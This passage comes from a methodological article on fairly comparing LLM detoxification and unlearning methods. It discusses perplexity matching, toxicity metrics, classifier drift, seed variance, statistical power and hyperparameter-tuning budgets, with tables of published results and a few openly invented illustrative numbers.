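| DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |
| Vector from the toxicity classifier | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| Main direction shared by 128 toxic vectors | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| Single toxic vector from layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.30 |

DPO has lower toxicity and lower perplexity than two of the vectors. The single vector's perplexity is 0.04 lower than DPO's, but that is far too little to make up for toxicity that is almost 0.1 higher. DPO is therefore better than these vectors at a perplexity of about 23.3. The experiment doesn't show whether it would still be better at 22 or 26.

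Some methods have no convenient strength setting. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, proposed a way to add one after training. They studied unlearning and mixed the weights from before and after it:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the model is the original, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the fully unlearned one. Each method was compared at the largest $\alpha$ that kept most of the original score on knowledge the model should retain. The comparison measured how much unwanted knowledge was left, using extraction strength, which is roughly the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word after seeing its beginning.

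The main example compares NPO with gradient ascent, which trains the model to give unwanted text a lower probability. Before retention was aligned, gradient ascent removed more knowledge but retained less than NPO, so neither was clearly better. Gradient ascent had left the model useless, with scores near zero on both the knowledge to be removed and the knowledge to be kept. After retention was aligned, NPO performed better in this example.

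That result does not hold in all of their experiments. Across two models and three amounts of data to forget, NPO left less of the exact unwanted text in three of the six cases, and gradient ascent left less in the other three. When the questions and answers were rephrased, NPO did better in five of the six. The matching was also approximate. In one Llama-2-7B experiment, extraction strength was 0.11 after NPO and 0.70 after gradient ascent, but the values for the other knowledge, which were meant to match, were 0.72 and 0.78. A table of matched results should still show how much fluency or other knowledge each method lost.

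Weight mixing suits ProFS particularly well. ProFS multiplies a weight matrix $W$ by $I - P$, where $P$ projects onto the toxic directions, and mixing the edited matrix with the original gives

$$(1-\alpha)W + \alpha(I-P)W = (I - \alpha P)W$$

An $\alpha$ of 0.5 removes half of the matrix's output along each toxic direction. Researchers could try ten values of $\alpha$ in one afternoon and get a full curve for ProFS instead of two points.

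However, mixing can only weaken a method. It could lower ProFS's perplexity to DPO's 29.78, but hardly any of the edit would be left, and we would learn little from the comparison. It would be more informative to strengthen DPO, with a higher learning rate, a lower $\beta$ or more updates, until its perplexity reached 30.37 and 32.50.

A mixed model also differs from the model the same method would have produced at a gentler setting. Wang, Han and colleagues prefer mixing because retraining at many settings takes a lot of compute and the results are often erratic. But if a method works much better with gentler training from the start, mixing will make it look worse than it is. Researchers can adjust the strength of steering and decoding methods directly, so these methods don't need mixing.

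### Two papers that varied the strength

Lu and colleagues plotted toxicity against perplexity for UniDetox and three baselines at different settings, with a separate plot for each model. They report that UniDetox's points cluster where both are low, while the baselines' points are more scattered. At the same strength setting, for example, LM-Steer raised perplexity to 52.35 on OPT-6.7B but only to 10.16 on LLaMA2-7B.

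This plot is much more useful than a single row per method. It supports Lu and colleagues' claim that UniDetox is less sensitive to its settings, which matters to anyone who can't run a search over them. But each cloud's spread also depends on how wide a range of settings the researchers tried. A baseline that does badly at some settings can still do very well at its best one, so the fair comparison is between the lower-left edges of the clouds, not their centers.

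Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, set the strength differently. Their method steers a small number of attention heads, chosen by an estimate of how far each head causes toxic output. It adds a vector to the output $z$ of each chosen head:

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\sigma\,v$$

The direction $v$ is the average difference between activations on nontoxic and toxic text, $\sigma$ is the spread of the activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength. Wang, Chen and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 5 and chose the number of heads for each model: 36 for LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-7B, 18 for Vicuna-7B and 5 for Mistral-7B. The baseline, inference-time intervention (ITI), steers the same way but picks the heads from which a simple classifier can best detect toxicity.

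CausalDetox had lower toxicity than ITI in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the researchers did not match the two methods' perplexity. In eight of the 12, CausalDetox also had lower perplexity, so it was better on both measures at the settings tested. In the other four, its perplexity was 0.06 to 0.77 higher, and we can't tell which method would have lower toxicity at equal perplexity. This is fairly good evidence for CausalDetox's way of choosing heads, though the published search over intervention strengths on this task covers only CausalDetox. ITI might also have done better with a different number of heads.

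The search also shows that the strength of the effect can vary even when $\alpha$ is fixed. These results are for toxic sentences from the ParaDetox dataset. An AI judge, GPT-4o mini, rated fluency from 0 to 2.

| Model | Heads | $\alpha$ | Toxicity | Perplexity | Judged fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 5 | 0.248 | 10.48 | 1.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 2 | 0.289 | 9.47 | 1.79 |
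| Mistral-7B | 18 | 5 | 0.046 | 71.76 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 5 | 0.386 | 13.25 | 1.28 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 72 | 5 | 0.323 | 13.97 | 1.28 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.88 | 0.45 |

With 18 heads and an $\alpha$ of 5, LLaMA-3-8B became almost a fifth less toxic with barely any rise in perplexity from the original 13.00, but Mistral-7B produced mostly gibberish. Wang, Chen and colleagues nevertheless call 18 or 36 heads at this $\alpha$ the best choice across all architectures. Both near-zero toxicity scores come from broken models, which would have ranked first in a table that reported only toxicity.

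Greater strength does not always reduce toxicity. With 72 heads on Qwen-7B, doubling $\alpha$ raised toxicity from 0.411 to 0.439 and perplexity from 12.56 to 17.11. This is why $T_M(c)$ uses the best setting within a perplexity limit rather than the one whose perplexity equals the limit.

### What perplexity misses

Matching two methods on perplexity is fair only if perplexity captures the damage they do. Lu and colleagues also used several other measures, and on Falcon-7B these measures lead to opposite conclusions. Toxicity here is measured for the groups that the toxic training data covered. Diversity is the number of distinct two-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

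| Falcon-7B | Toxicity | Perplexity of generated text | Diversity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.60 | 10.69 | 0.43 | 39.3% |
| DExperts | 0.30 | 28.71 | 0.38 | 37.9% |
| UniDetox, higher learning rate | 0.33 | 7.85 | 0.23 | 34.0% |

UniDetox has far better perplexity than DExperts and even improves on the original model. However, DExperts has slightly lower toxicity than UniDetox and scores better on both diversity and MMLU. The metrics also conflict on OPT-6.7B, where UniDetox cut perplexity from 17.30 to 10.62 while diversity fell from 0.41 to 0.27 and MMLU from 34.4% to 30.2%. A model can lower the perplexity of its output by becoming more repetitive, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

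Perplexity can also stay almost flat while the text gets worse. When Wang, Chen and colleagues applied ITI to Qwen-7B on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups, perplexity rose only from 9.53 to 9.82, but the judge's fluency rating fell from 1.58 to 1.14. They also had two people rate 60 LLaMA-3-8B outputs per method. The raters scored CausalDetox better than ITI on both toxicity and fluency, but the toxicity difference (0.184 versus 0.203) amounts to about one output in 60, and both raters were authors of the paper.

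Detoxification can also reduce abilities other than fluency. At the settings used for its main results, CausalDetox lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems by 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Vicuna-7B had the largest drop, from 46.0% to 40.5%, while its perplexity on ParaDetox rose only from 12.88 to 13.89.

Replacing perplexity with a single test of ability has the same weakness. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a benchmark study of 12 unlearning methods, found that NPO kept about as much multiple-choice ability as methods that disturb hidden states, but did substantially worse on open-ended answers. Researchers who matched these methods on multiple-choice scores would have thought they were equally harmful to the model's abilities.

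Perplexity can also hide damage to particular kinds of language, because its logarithm is an average over tokens. If a share $w$ of the test tokens is in some dialect and perplexity on that part doubles, overall perplexity is multiplied by $2^w$. With $w$ at 2%, a perplexity of 29.70 becomes 30.1. That is a smaller rise than ProFS's milder edit caused, and readers would probably conclude that the method did no harm. The Wikipedia text in WikiText-2 may be less than 2% dialect.

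In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu and colleagues warned that detoxification can suppress harmless language, and Wang, Chen and colleagues still cite the paper for this risk. Toxicity classifiers and filters can treat a dialect or the name of a minority group as a sign of toxicity. A model that learns from them may get worse at writing in that dialect or about that group while its toxicity score improves.

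Recent evidence on dialects is scarce, but some exists for languages. Beniwal and colleagues measured perplexity on neutral text in seven languages before and after detoxifying a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. After training on English sentences, average perplexity rose only from 35 to 41, but it more than doubled in German (from 17.7 to 41.5) and Hindi (from 8.8 to 19.0), and it fell in Arabic. Dialects of one language are much closer to each other than German and Hindi are, so the change in perplexity may vary less between them.

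Uppaal and colleagues checked how a Mistral 7B model edited with ProFS handles sensitive vocabulary by asking it to explain the history of a swear word and why slurs are harmful. It answered both questions sensibly, but two answers can't establish how often the model would fail. A better test would measure perplexity separately on harmless text that mentions minority groups or uses their dialects, and require every method to stay within the same limit on that text. The annotated portion of ToxiGen includes 3,747 nontoxic sentences that could supply some of the text mentioning minority groups.

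## What has to be the same when outputs are generated and scored?

Differences in how outputs are generated and scored can reverse the ranking of two methods, even if researchers trained, tuned and stopped both fairly. Scores depend on the prompts, the length and number of outputs, the sampling temperature and the classifier, as well as on chance. Every method in a table needs the same prompts, generation settings and classifier, so scores from older papers are rarely safe to copy.

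### Two toxicity metrics

Most detoxification papers use one or both of two metrics from Gehman and colleagues. Both start with $K$ continuations for each of $N$ prompts, where continuation $y_{ij}$ gets a toxicity score $t(y_{ij})$ between 0 and 1. Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) is the worst score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts:

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \le K} t(y_{ij})$$

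Toxicity probability (TP) is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or higher.

Both metrics rise with $K$. If every continuation has an independent chance $p$ of being toxic, TP is $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 2\%$, the same model has a TP of 18% with 10 continuations and 40% with 25.

The number of continuations sampled per prompt can also change which method looks better if the metric is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Suppose method A produces toxic text half the time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest, while method B produces it 2% of the time on every prompt. With one continuation per prompt, B looks better because its expected score is 2% and A's is 5%. With 25 independently sampled continuations, A looks better because its expected score is about 10% and B's is about 40%.

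| Continuations per prompt | TP of method A | TP of method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| 25 | 10.0% | 39.7% |

B looks better than A with one continuation, ties with A with five, and looks four times as bad as A with 25. The share of all continuations that are toxic is a useful addition to the two standard metrics because its expected value is 5% for A and 2% for B at any $K$.

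### Prompts, length and temperature

Li and colleagues tested several methods on GPT-2 Large with 5,000 toxic and 5,000 nontoxic prompts, generating 25 continuations per prompt. The methods included DisCup, which learns a control prompt with help from a classifier, and Goodtriever, which retrieves labeled text while the model generates text.

| Method | EMT, toxic prompts | TP, toxic prompts | EMT, nontoxic prompts | TP, nontoxic prompts |
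|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.712 | 0.839 | 0.401 | 0.296 |
| DisCup | 0.406 | 0.365 | 0.195 | 0.051 |
| Goodtriever | 0.394 | 0.287 | 0.234 | 0.055 |
| DExperts | 0.339 | 0.158 | 0.201 | 0.021 |

Goodtriever does better than DisCup on toxic prompts and worse on nontoxic ones, so the mix of prompts can determine which ranks higher. The ranking can also depend on the metric. On nontoxic prompts, DisCup has a slightly lower EMT than DExperts but more than twice its TP. This is possible because EMT also reflects differences between scores below 0.5, which don't affect TP.

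Longer outputs give a model more chances to write something toxic. Gehman and colleagues allowed 20 tokens. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google model, allowed 100 on the same dataset, and *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual benchmark, allowed 512. If each token had a 0.1% chance of starting a toxic passage, an output would have a 2% chance of containing one at 20 tokens, 9.5% at 100 and 40% at 512.

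The classifier may not score all of a long output, however. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit missing from its documentation. In English, that is about a quarter of a 512-token text, so a method that only delayed the first insult past that point would appear successful.

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* used 0.7, while *GLaM* used 1 but sampled only from the 40 most likely tokens. As the temperature falls, the continuations of a prompt become more alike, and near zero they are almost identical, so sampling 25 of them reveals little more than sampling one.

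The rules for counting toxic continuations can also differ. HELM, a benchmark of language models, samples five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023, *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*) found that HELM counts identical toxic continuations once but still divides by five. A model that repeats one toxic sentence five times therefore gets a toxic share of 20%, while a model that writes five different ones gets 100%.

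### Why old scores cannot go into a new table

To measure how much Perspective's scores had changed, Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. Gehman and colleagues had scored them before September 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676 (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to nontoxic, and 232 changed from nontoxic to toxic.

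Old and new scores aren't comparable, even though the classifier has improved. Many of the new scores are clearly better. For example, the score for a harmless fragment about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01.

The effect on detoxification papers can be large. UDDIA, a method from late 2022, adjusts the model while it generates text. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same published outputs a few months later, UDDIA's EMT fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. An equally good new method scored then would have appeared 9.6 points less toxic than UDDIA's published result. Rescoring usually lowered toxicity scores, so copying old results tends to favor the newest method.

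Subtracting a constant from the old scores would not fix this, because the methods did not all shift by the same amount. Relative to the other baselines, UDDIA looked more toxic after rescoring, while DAPT, the clean-text method, looked less toxic. On HELM, which was only about six months old, rescoring changed the toxic share of 13 of the 37 models and the rank of 24. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

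Researchers need to rescore the prompts as well as the outputs. Many prompts with an old "toxic" label are harmless by the newer standard, and models seldom respond to them with abuse. Keeping the old labels therefore makes models look safer on toxic prompts than they are.

Li and colleagues followed this advice for DeStein and scored the prompts and all baselines with the same version of Perspective. They counted 11,685 toxic prompts, only nine more than Pozzobon and colleagues had. (Their table swaps the toxic and nontoxic labels.) Using a single version makes their comparison of DeStein with older methods much more trustworthy than one that relies on scores from earlier papers.

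Even if the classifier never changed, copying scores from another paper would not be safe. Lu and colleagues and Shao and colleagues both scored the unchanged LLaMA2-7B with Detoxify, using 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and the same sampling rule. For prompts about people with disabilities, Lu and colleagues got a TP of 0.49 and Shao and colleagues got 0.55. Chance in generation is an unlikely explanation, because Lu and colleagues' five runs had a standard deviation of only 0.02. Something else in the two setups must differ. Anyone who adds a method to such a table should also rerun the unchanged model and the baselines.

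### What replaces Perspective

Drift will become impossible to correct when the service closes on December 31, because nobody will be able to rescore old outputs or put new ones on the same scale. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February 2026 and offers no help with migration.

Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve part of the record. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective, but not to score a new model's output. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights and a fixed version.

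Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, and four of the papers discussed above rely on it. Its weights are public, so a researcher can run the same version years later. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. According to its documentation, it classifies profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent.

OpenAI's free moderation service has a fixed list of 13 categories, but its model name always points to the latest version, so its scores could drift as Perspective's did. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma have downloadable weights and take their definition of harm from a written prompt. This is flexible, but two papers that use the same model with different prompts are using different classifiers.

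The choice of classifier can change a conclusion. Lu and colleagues scored their methods with both Detoxify and Perspective. The table gives TP on LLaMA2-7B for the groups that the toxic training data covered, with the standard deviation over five runs in brackets.

| Method | Detoxify | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.58 (0.01) | 0.42 (0.01) |
| LM-Steer | 0.47 (0.03) | 0.19 (0.01) |
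| DExperts | 0.45 (0.03) | 0.26 (0.01) |
| UniDetox, higher learning rate | 0.29 (0.01) | 0.14 (0.01) |

DExperts and LM-Steer are about equal when scored with Detoxify, where the gap of 0.02 is roughly one standard error, but LM-Steer is clearly better when scored with Perspective, where the gap is 11 standard errors. UniDetox comes first with both classifiers, so its ranking is more certain. The unchanged model's scores also show that a threshold of 0.5 is not equivalent for the two classifiers.

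Agreement between these two classifiers is weaker evidence than it seems, because Detoxify was trained on comments that Jigsaw published and reflects much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. A better check would use human ratings or a classifier trained on unrelated data.

### Training against the scorer

A method has an unfair advantage if its training uses the same classifier that later scores it. The method can then lower its toxicity score either by removing toxicity or by training the model to produce toxic text that the classifier scores too low.

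Suppose 30% of a model's outputs contain open insults, which the classifier catches, and another 10% contain veiled ones, which it misses. Method A trains against the classifier and reduces open insults to 3% of outputs, but leaves all the veiled ones. Method B learns from human labels and leaves a quarter of each kind. By the classifier's count, the rates are 3% for A and 7.5% for B, but the true rates are 13% and 10%. Fresh prompts and extra seeds would remove the winner's curse but not this bias, because the classifier makes the same mistakes every time.

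Shao and colleagues' HSPD is the clearest case because it uses Detoxify in both roles. DeStein has a weaker link to its scorer. Li and colleagues used Perspective to find the 500 most toxic of 10,000 GPT-2 outputs, built their steering vector from these, and then evaluated with Perspective. They used the classifier to pick examples of what to avoid, not to reward the detoxified text directly.

Li and colleagues also used two language models to compare DeStein's outputs with those of DExperts on 100 prompts. GPT-4 chose DeStein 79% of the time, and Google's Gemini chose it 63% of the time, with 16% ties. Gemini is the more independent judge because GPT-4 had generated the nontoxic examples used to build DeStein's vector. Both models' judgments combine toxicity with relevance to the prompt. The instructions printed in the paper also put DeStein's text first, and language models can be biased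 toward an answer because of its position.

### The 2026 replication of DExperts

In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) repeated part of the DExperts experiments on GPT-2 small. They used the auxiliary models that the DExperts developers had released and generated one 20-token continuation for each prompt in a subset of RealToxicityPrompts. By Perspective's scores, 4.2% of the unchanged model's outputs were toxic, and none of the DExperts outputs were.

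This reproduces the direction of the original result, but on a much easier test. With only one continuation per prompt, the experiment can't give either of the usual metrics, which are calculated from 25 samples per prompt. The paper also doesn't state the number of prompts, which is needed to interpret a score of zero. If none of $n$ independent outputs is toxic, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. That is 0.3% for 1,000 prompts but 3% for 100, which is not far below the original 4.2%.

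The two conditions also differed slightly. Surana and colleagues list a repetition penalty, which discourages words that have already appeared, only for the DExperts runs. This penalty might have lowered toxicity slightly by itself. The study also reused released models, so it tests the decoding method but not whether retraining the auxiliary models would give the same result.

On ToxiGen, the set of statements about minority groups, Perspective rated 1.5% of the DExperts outputs as toxic. Surana and colleagues conclude that the method is brittle against implicit hate speech. But they report no score for the unchanged GPT-2 on these prompts, so DExperts may have removed most of the toxicity there too. They also allowed outputs of 30 tokens instead of 20, leaving more room for toxic text. Perspective often misses implicit hate, so the true rate could be well above 1.5%.

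The study didn't measure perplexity, so it can't support the claim that DExperts keeps text fluent. It found DExperts about ten times slower than the unchanged model, while Li and colleagues found it 3.5 times slower. Running three models of equal size should take roughly three times as long as running one, so much of the tenfold slowdown probably comes from the implementation.

Li and colleagues' own DExperts baseline is stronger evidence for the original claim, because they were promoting a rival method and had no reason to favor DExperts. With 25 continuations per prompt on GPT-2 Large, DExperts lowered EMT from 0.557 to 0.270, and only DeStein had lower toxicity. However, DExperts also raised perplexity from 27 to 74, the highest in their table. Together, the two studies give good support to the claim that DExperts sharply reduces toxicity on GPT-2 models, but little support to the claim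 that it does so without harming the text.

### Training seeds and sampling seeds

A seed fixes the random choices in a run. The sampling seed determines which words a finished model samples. The training seed determines the order of the examples, the starting values of LoRA's matrices and which inputs dropout removes, so changing it requires training another model.

Suppose a researcher trains $T$ models with one method and generates a full set of outputs $S$ times from each. If the two kinds of noise have standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{sample}}$, the standard error of the method's average score is

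$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{sample}}^2}{TS}}$$

Generating more outputs from each trained model reduces only the error from sampling, not the error from variation between training runs. With $\sigma_{\text{train}} = 0.02$ and $\sigma_{\text{sample}} = 0.01$, one trained model with 100 sets of outputs has a standard error of 0.020. Five trained models with one set each have a standard error of 0.010, with one-twentieth as much generated text.

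Papers often don't make clear which seed they varied. Lu and colleagues report five runs "with different random seeds" and standard deviations in TP of up to 0.05. The unchanged models have standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.04, which must come from sampling because these models have no detoxification training to repeat. UniDetox varies by about the same amount, so either retraining it adds little noise or all five runs used one trained model.

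Researchers have to vary the training seed to support a claim about a method, but varying the sampling seed is enough for a claim about one set of released weights. Methods without gradient training, such as ProFS and DeStein, still depend on which text pairs the researchers draw, so they should vary the pairs instead of the training seed.

The number of runs needed depends on the gap between the methods. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

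$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between complete runs, including retraining. With $\sigma = 0.02$, the formula gives these numbers:

| True gap in toxicity | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.03 | 7 |
| 0.02 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 63 |

When the number of runs is small, the formula slightly underestimates how many are needed, so one or two more are advisable. Halving the noise cuts the required number of runs to a quarter. Three seeds per method, a common choice, are enough to reliably detect a gap of 0.05 but not one of 0.02 or 0.03, and several margins in the papers above are that small.

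Repeating a run with different seeds also doesn't measure the noise from the choice of prompts. Lu and colleagues' test set has 940 prompts. At a TP of 0.5, a different random set of that size would shift the score by about 0.016, which is within the range of variation between their runs. Using the same prompts for every method removes much of this noise from the comparison, because a hard set of prompts raises every method's score. The researcher can then calculate the difference between two methods on each prompt and base the error bar on those differences.

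## How can a fair comparison be run on a limited budget?

Tuning every method properly takes little compute on a small model. Training four methods on GPT-2 medium, with 12 configurations each and five final seeds, takes about 3.5 hours on one GPU. Scoring the output probably takes longer. Training alone can take days on a model with 7 billion parameters, so researchers have to decide what to leave out.

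### A protocol

Each step below settles something that researchers could otherwise adjust after seeing the results.

1. State whether the comparison asks why a method works, which method is best after tuning, or which works best out of the box. Otherwise it is tempting to pick the question that the results answer most favorably. The remaining steps are for methods compared after tuning.
2. Fix the base model, the training pairs, the validation and test prompts, the generation settings and the version of the classifier. Without this, an apparent gain may come from better data or a more lenient scorer.
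3. Write down the search range, the number of configurations and the stopping rule for each method. This prevents the new method from quietly getting extra tries.
4. Choose each method's configuration on the validation prompts, taking the lowest toxicity among those that keep perplexity within a set limit, such as 10% above the unchanged model's. The limit stops a method from winning by breaking the model.
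5. If the best value of a setting lies at the edge of its range, widen the range and search again. Otherwise a badly placed range can look like a weak method.
6. Retrain each chosen configuration with new seeds and ignore its score from the search, which was probably lucky.
7. Run the retrained models once on the test prompts. Anyone who changes a setting after seeing the test results has turned the test prompts into validation prompts.
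8. Publish every configuration tried, with its validation scores, including the failures. Readers can then check the ranges and work out the expected best score for a smaller budget.

Even a careful search can cover too narrow a range to include the best value. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared nine unlearning methods on two models that take images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. For each of the eight methods that have a learning rate, they tried four rates on each model. In 12 of these 16 searches, the best rate was at the edge of the range, and in 11 of those 12 it was the highest rate tried.

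The upper limit on the learning rate may have changed the ranking. KL Min lowers the probability of unwanted answers while a KL penalty protects the rest of the model's knowledge. On LLaVA, the search selected the highest rate in its range, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and KL Min came third. On Qwen3, the search again selected the highest rate, but this was only $2 \times 10^{-5}$. KL Min removed only 2 to 3% of the unwanted knowledge and came seventh. A higher rate might have worked much better. Researchers can plan for this by reserving some configurations to extend the search, for example by using ten for the first grid and keeping two for the extension.

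Publishing the whole hyperparameter search takes little work, but few of the 50 papers from 2018 that Dodge and colleagues checked for *Show Your Work* did so. While 74% gave at least some of the best settings, only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the search ranges. Readers need the number of trials and the search ranges to judge whether a baseline was tuned fairly.

### What the plan costs

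Testing 12 configurations for each of four methods takes 48 search runs, and five final seeds per method add 20. For DPO, NPO and REPO, the 12 configurations could combine six learning rates with two values of a second setting. For ProFS, they could combine four values for the number of directions with three choices of first layer.

Uppaal and colleagues report that DPO on GPT-2 medium with 500 pairs took 187 seconds on one NVIDIA RTX A6000. The training times in the table are based on the assumption that every method takes this long. The text generation times are estimated for 25 continuations of each of 300 validation prompts and the 1,199 challenge prompts, at 6.1 seconds per 100 continuations, the speed measured for GPT-2 Large in the DeStein experiments.

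| Part of the plan | Amount | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 48 training runs | 2.5 hours |
| Final seeds | 20 training runs | 1.0 hour |
| Validation text | 360,000 continuations | 6.1 hours |
| Test text | 600,000 continuations | 10.2 hours |

The plan fits into a day. ProFS takes only 16 seconds per run, which would cut the training time to about 2.7 hours. Generating text with GPT-2 medium in large batches should also be much faster than the table assumes. But scoring five checkpoints per search run would require five times as much validation text. Sampling only five continuations per prompt during the search would offset this increase, provided researchers select on the share of toxic continuations, whose expected value doesn't depend on the number sampled.

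The training estimate is for short runs. Lee and colleagues' original DPO run took about 1,700 updates. If the 187 seconds covered one pass over 500 pairs, or 125 updates, a 1,700-update run would take about 42 minutes, and all 68 runs would take about two days. If the 187 seconds covered several passes, both times would be shorter.

Fees for a judge model can exceed the cost of GPU time. In *Learning What to Forget*, one pass of the final evaluation cost about $180 in judge fees. At that price, evaluating all 68 runs would cost about $12,200, and evaluating only the 20 final runs would cost $3,600. To avoid this expense, the researchers tuned on a cheaper substitute score. A substitute is safe only if it ranks configurations in much the same order as the final measure, and DPO's validation loss may not. Scoring a few configurations with both measures would show whether the rankings agree.

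For larger models, Uppaal and colleagues' total GPU time gives a rough upper limit on the time per run. Their roughly 150 experiments took about nine GPU-hours, excluding evaluation. The experiments included DPO with LoRA on four models of 6 to 7 billion parameters, each repeated on three samples of the data. Even if those 12 runs had used all nine hours, they would have averaged 45 minutes each. At that rate, 68 runs would take 51 hours. However, those DPO baselines may have stopped too early, so it would be prudent to allow three times as long, or about six days on one GPU. Larger datasets can take far more GPU time; the comparison of eight preference losses took 651 GPU-days.

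### What to cut first

When runs are limited, batch size is the first hyperparameter to stop tuning. Lee, Ko and colleagues recommend fixing it at a small or medium value and using the available runs to tune the learning rate, because in their LoRA experiments a good batch size could not make up for a poor learning rate.

The learning-rate grid can also be coarser than theirs, which had four values per factor of ten. Their published results on mathematics problems, for Gemma-3-1B with a batch size of 64, show how much a coarser grid could have reduced the best accuracy found. The last two columns give each method's best accuracy if the remaining learning rates had fallen in the least favorable places.

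| Method | Four rates per factor of ten | Two, worst case | One, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 20.46% | 19.83% | 17.54% |
| DoRA | 20.82% | 19.96% | 17.66% |
| Init[AB] | 20.98% | 20.08% | 17.89% |
| MiLoRA | 20.03% | 19.60% | 17.93% |
| PiSSA | 20.68% | 20.59% | 19.11% |

Testing two learning rates per factor of ten loses at most 0.9 points compared with the full grid. Testing only one can lose more than three, and the loss varies by method. On a shared grid of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and $2 \times 10^{-3}$, PiSSA would have finished 3.1 points ahead of plain LoRA, although the gap on the full grid is 0.22. Six rates at two per factor of ten cover a roughly 300-fold range, which should be enough for most methods.

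The next way to reduce the number of runs is to try the second setting only at the best learning rate. This cuts each method from 12 configurations to seven and the whole plan from 68 runs to 48, but it may miss a $\beta$ that works better at a different learning rate. All five final seeds are worth keeping, because using three would save only eight runs and would raise the smallest gap that the comparison can reliably detect from about 0.035 to 0.046, assuming a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs.

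If the plan still exceeds the budget, researchers should cut the new method's search before the baselines'. Dodge and colleagues point out that if a method with a small tuning budget beats one with a large budget, giving the winner more tuning would not change the conclusion. If the method with the larger budget wins, the extra tuning may be the reason. Testing four configurations of the new method and 12 of each baseline can therefore support a claim that the new method is better, but the comparison is inconclusive if the new method loses.

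### Objections to equal tuning

A full search is too expensive on the largest models, but one on a smaller model can narrow the range. Among the eight methods with a learning rate in Chew and colleagues' study, four had the same best rate on both models, and the other four had best rates that differed by a factor of two to five. After a search on one model, three rates per method may be enough on the next: the previous best, one about three times as high, and one about a third as high. This evidence is limited because the two models are of similar size and many of the best rates were at the edge of their ranges. The best $\beta$ for DPO also varied much more between models and tasks than these learning rates did. If researchers can afford only one run per method, they should use default settings for all methods and present the result as an out-of-the-box comparison.

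A second objection is that giving every method the same number of trials puts methods with many settings at a disadvantage. It does, but the disadvantage partly reflects the extra searching that users of those methods must also do. Dodge and colleagues estimated how much searching was needed on SciTail, a 2018 dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The paper that introduced SciTail compared a new model, DGEM, with three baselines. On average, a random search needed about 20 trials to reach DGEM's published accuracy but only two to reach the simplest baseline's. With larger budgets, all the models did substantially better than their published results. So DGEM may have had much more tuning than the baseline, but comparing them at two trials each would have been just as misleading, in the baseline's favor.

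Reporting results at several budgets avoids having to choose one. Developers can also reduce the amount of tuning by fixing minor settings at their defaults before the comparison starts. Older methods still have an advantage because years of use have shown which hyperparameter ranges work, and Dodge and colleagues doubt there is a simple way to correct for this.

Defenders of simple methods may also argue, reasonably, that needing no tuning is a merit. But the label "tuning-free" is not enough evidence of this, so a comparison has to measure how much tuning each method needs. Uppaal and colleagues call ProFS tuning-free because it involves no gradient training, yet they chose its number of directions by cross-validation and tested several ranges of layers, while they ran DPO with default settings.

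The best way to credit a method for being easy to tune is to report its default and tuned results side by side, as Alderete and colleagues did for LoRA and full fine-tuning. The toxicity scores in this table are invented, and the same perplexity limit applies to all of them.

| Method | Default settings | Best of 12 configurations | Configurations within 0.02 of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1 of 12 |
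| B | 0.24 | 0.22 | 8 of 12 |

Someone who will tune carefully should choose A, and someone who will run the code once should choose B. The last column shows how much a poor choice of settings is likely to matter. The defaults must date from before the comparison. A new method has no such defaults, so its developers should choose them on a different model, as UniDetox did, and then keep them fixed.

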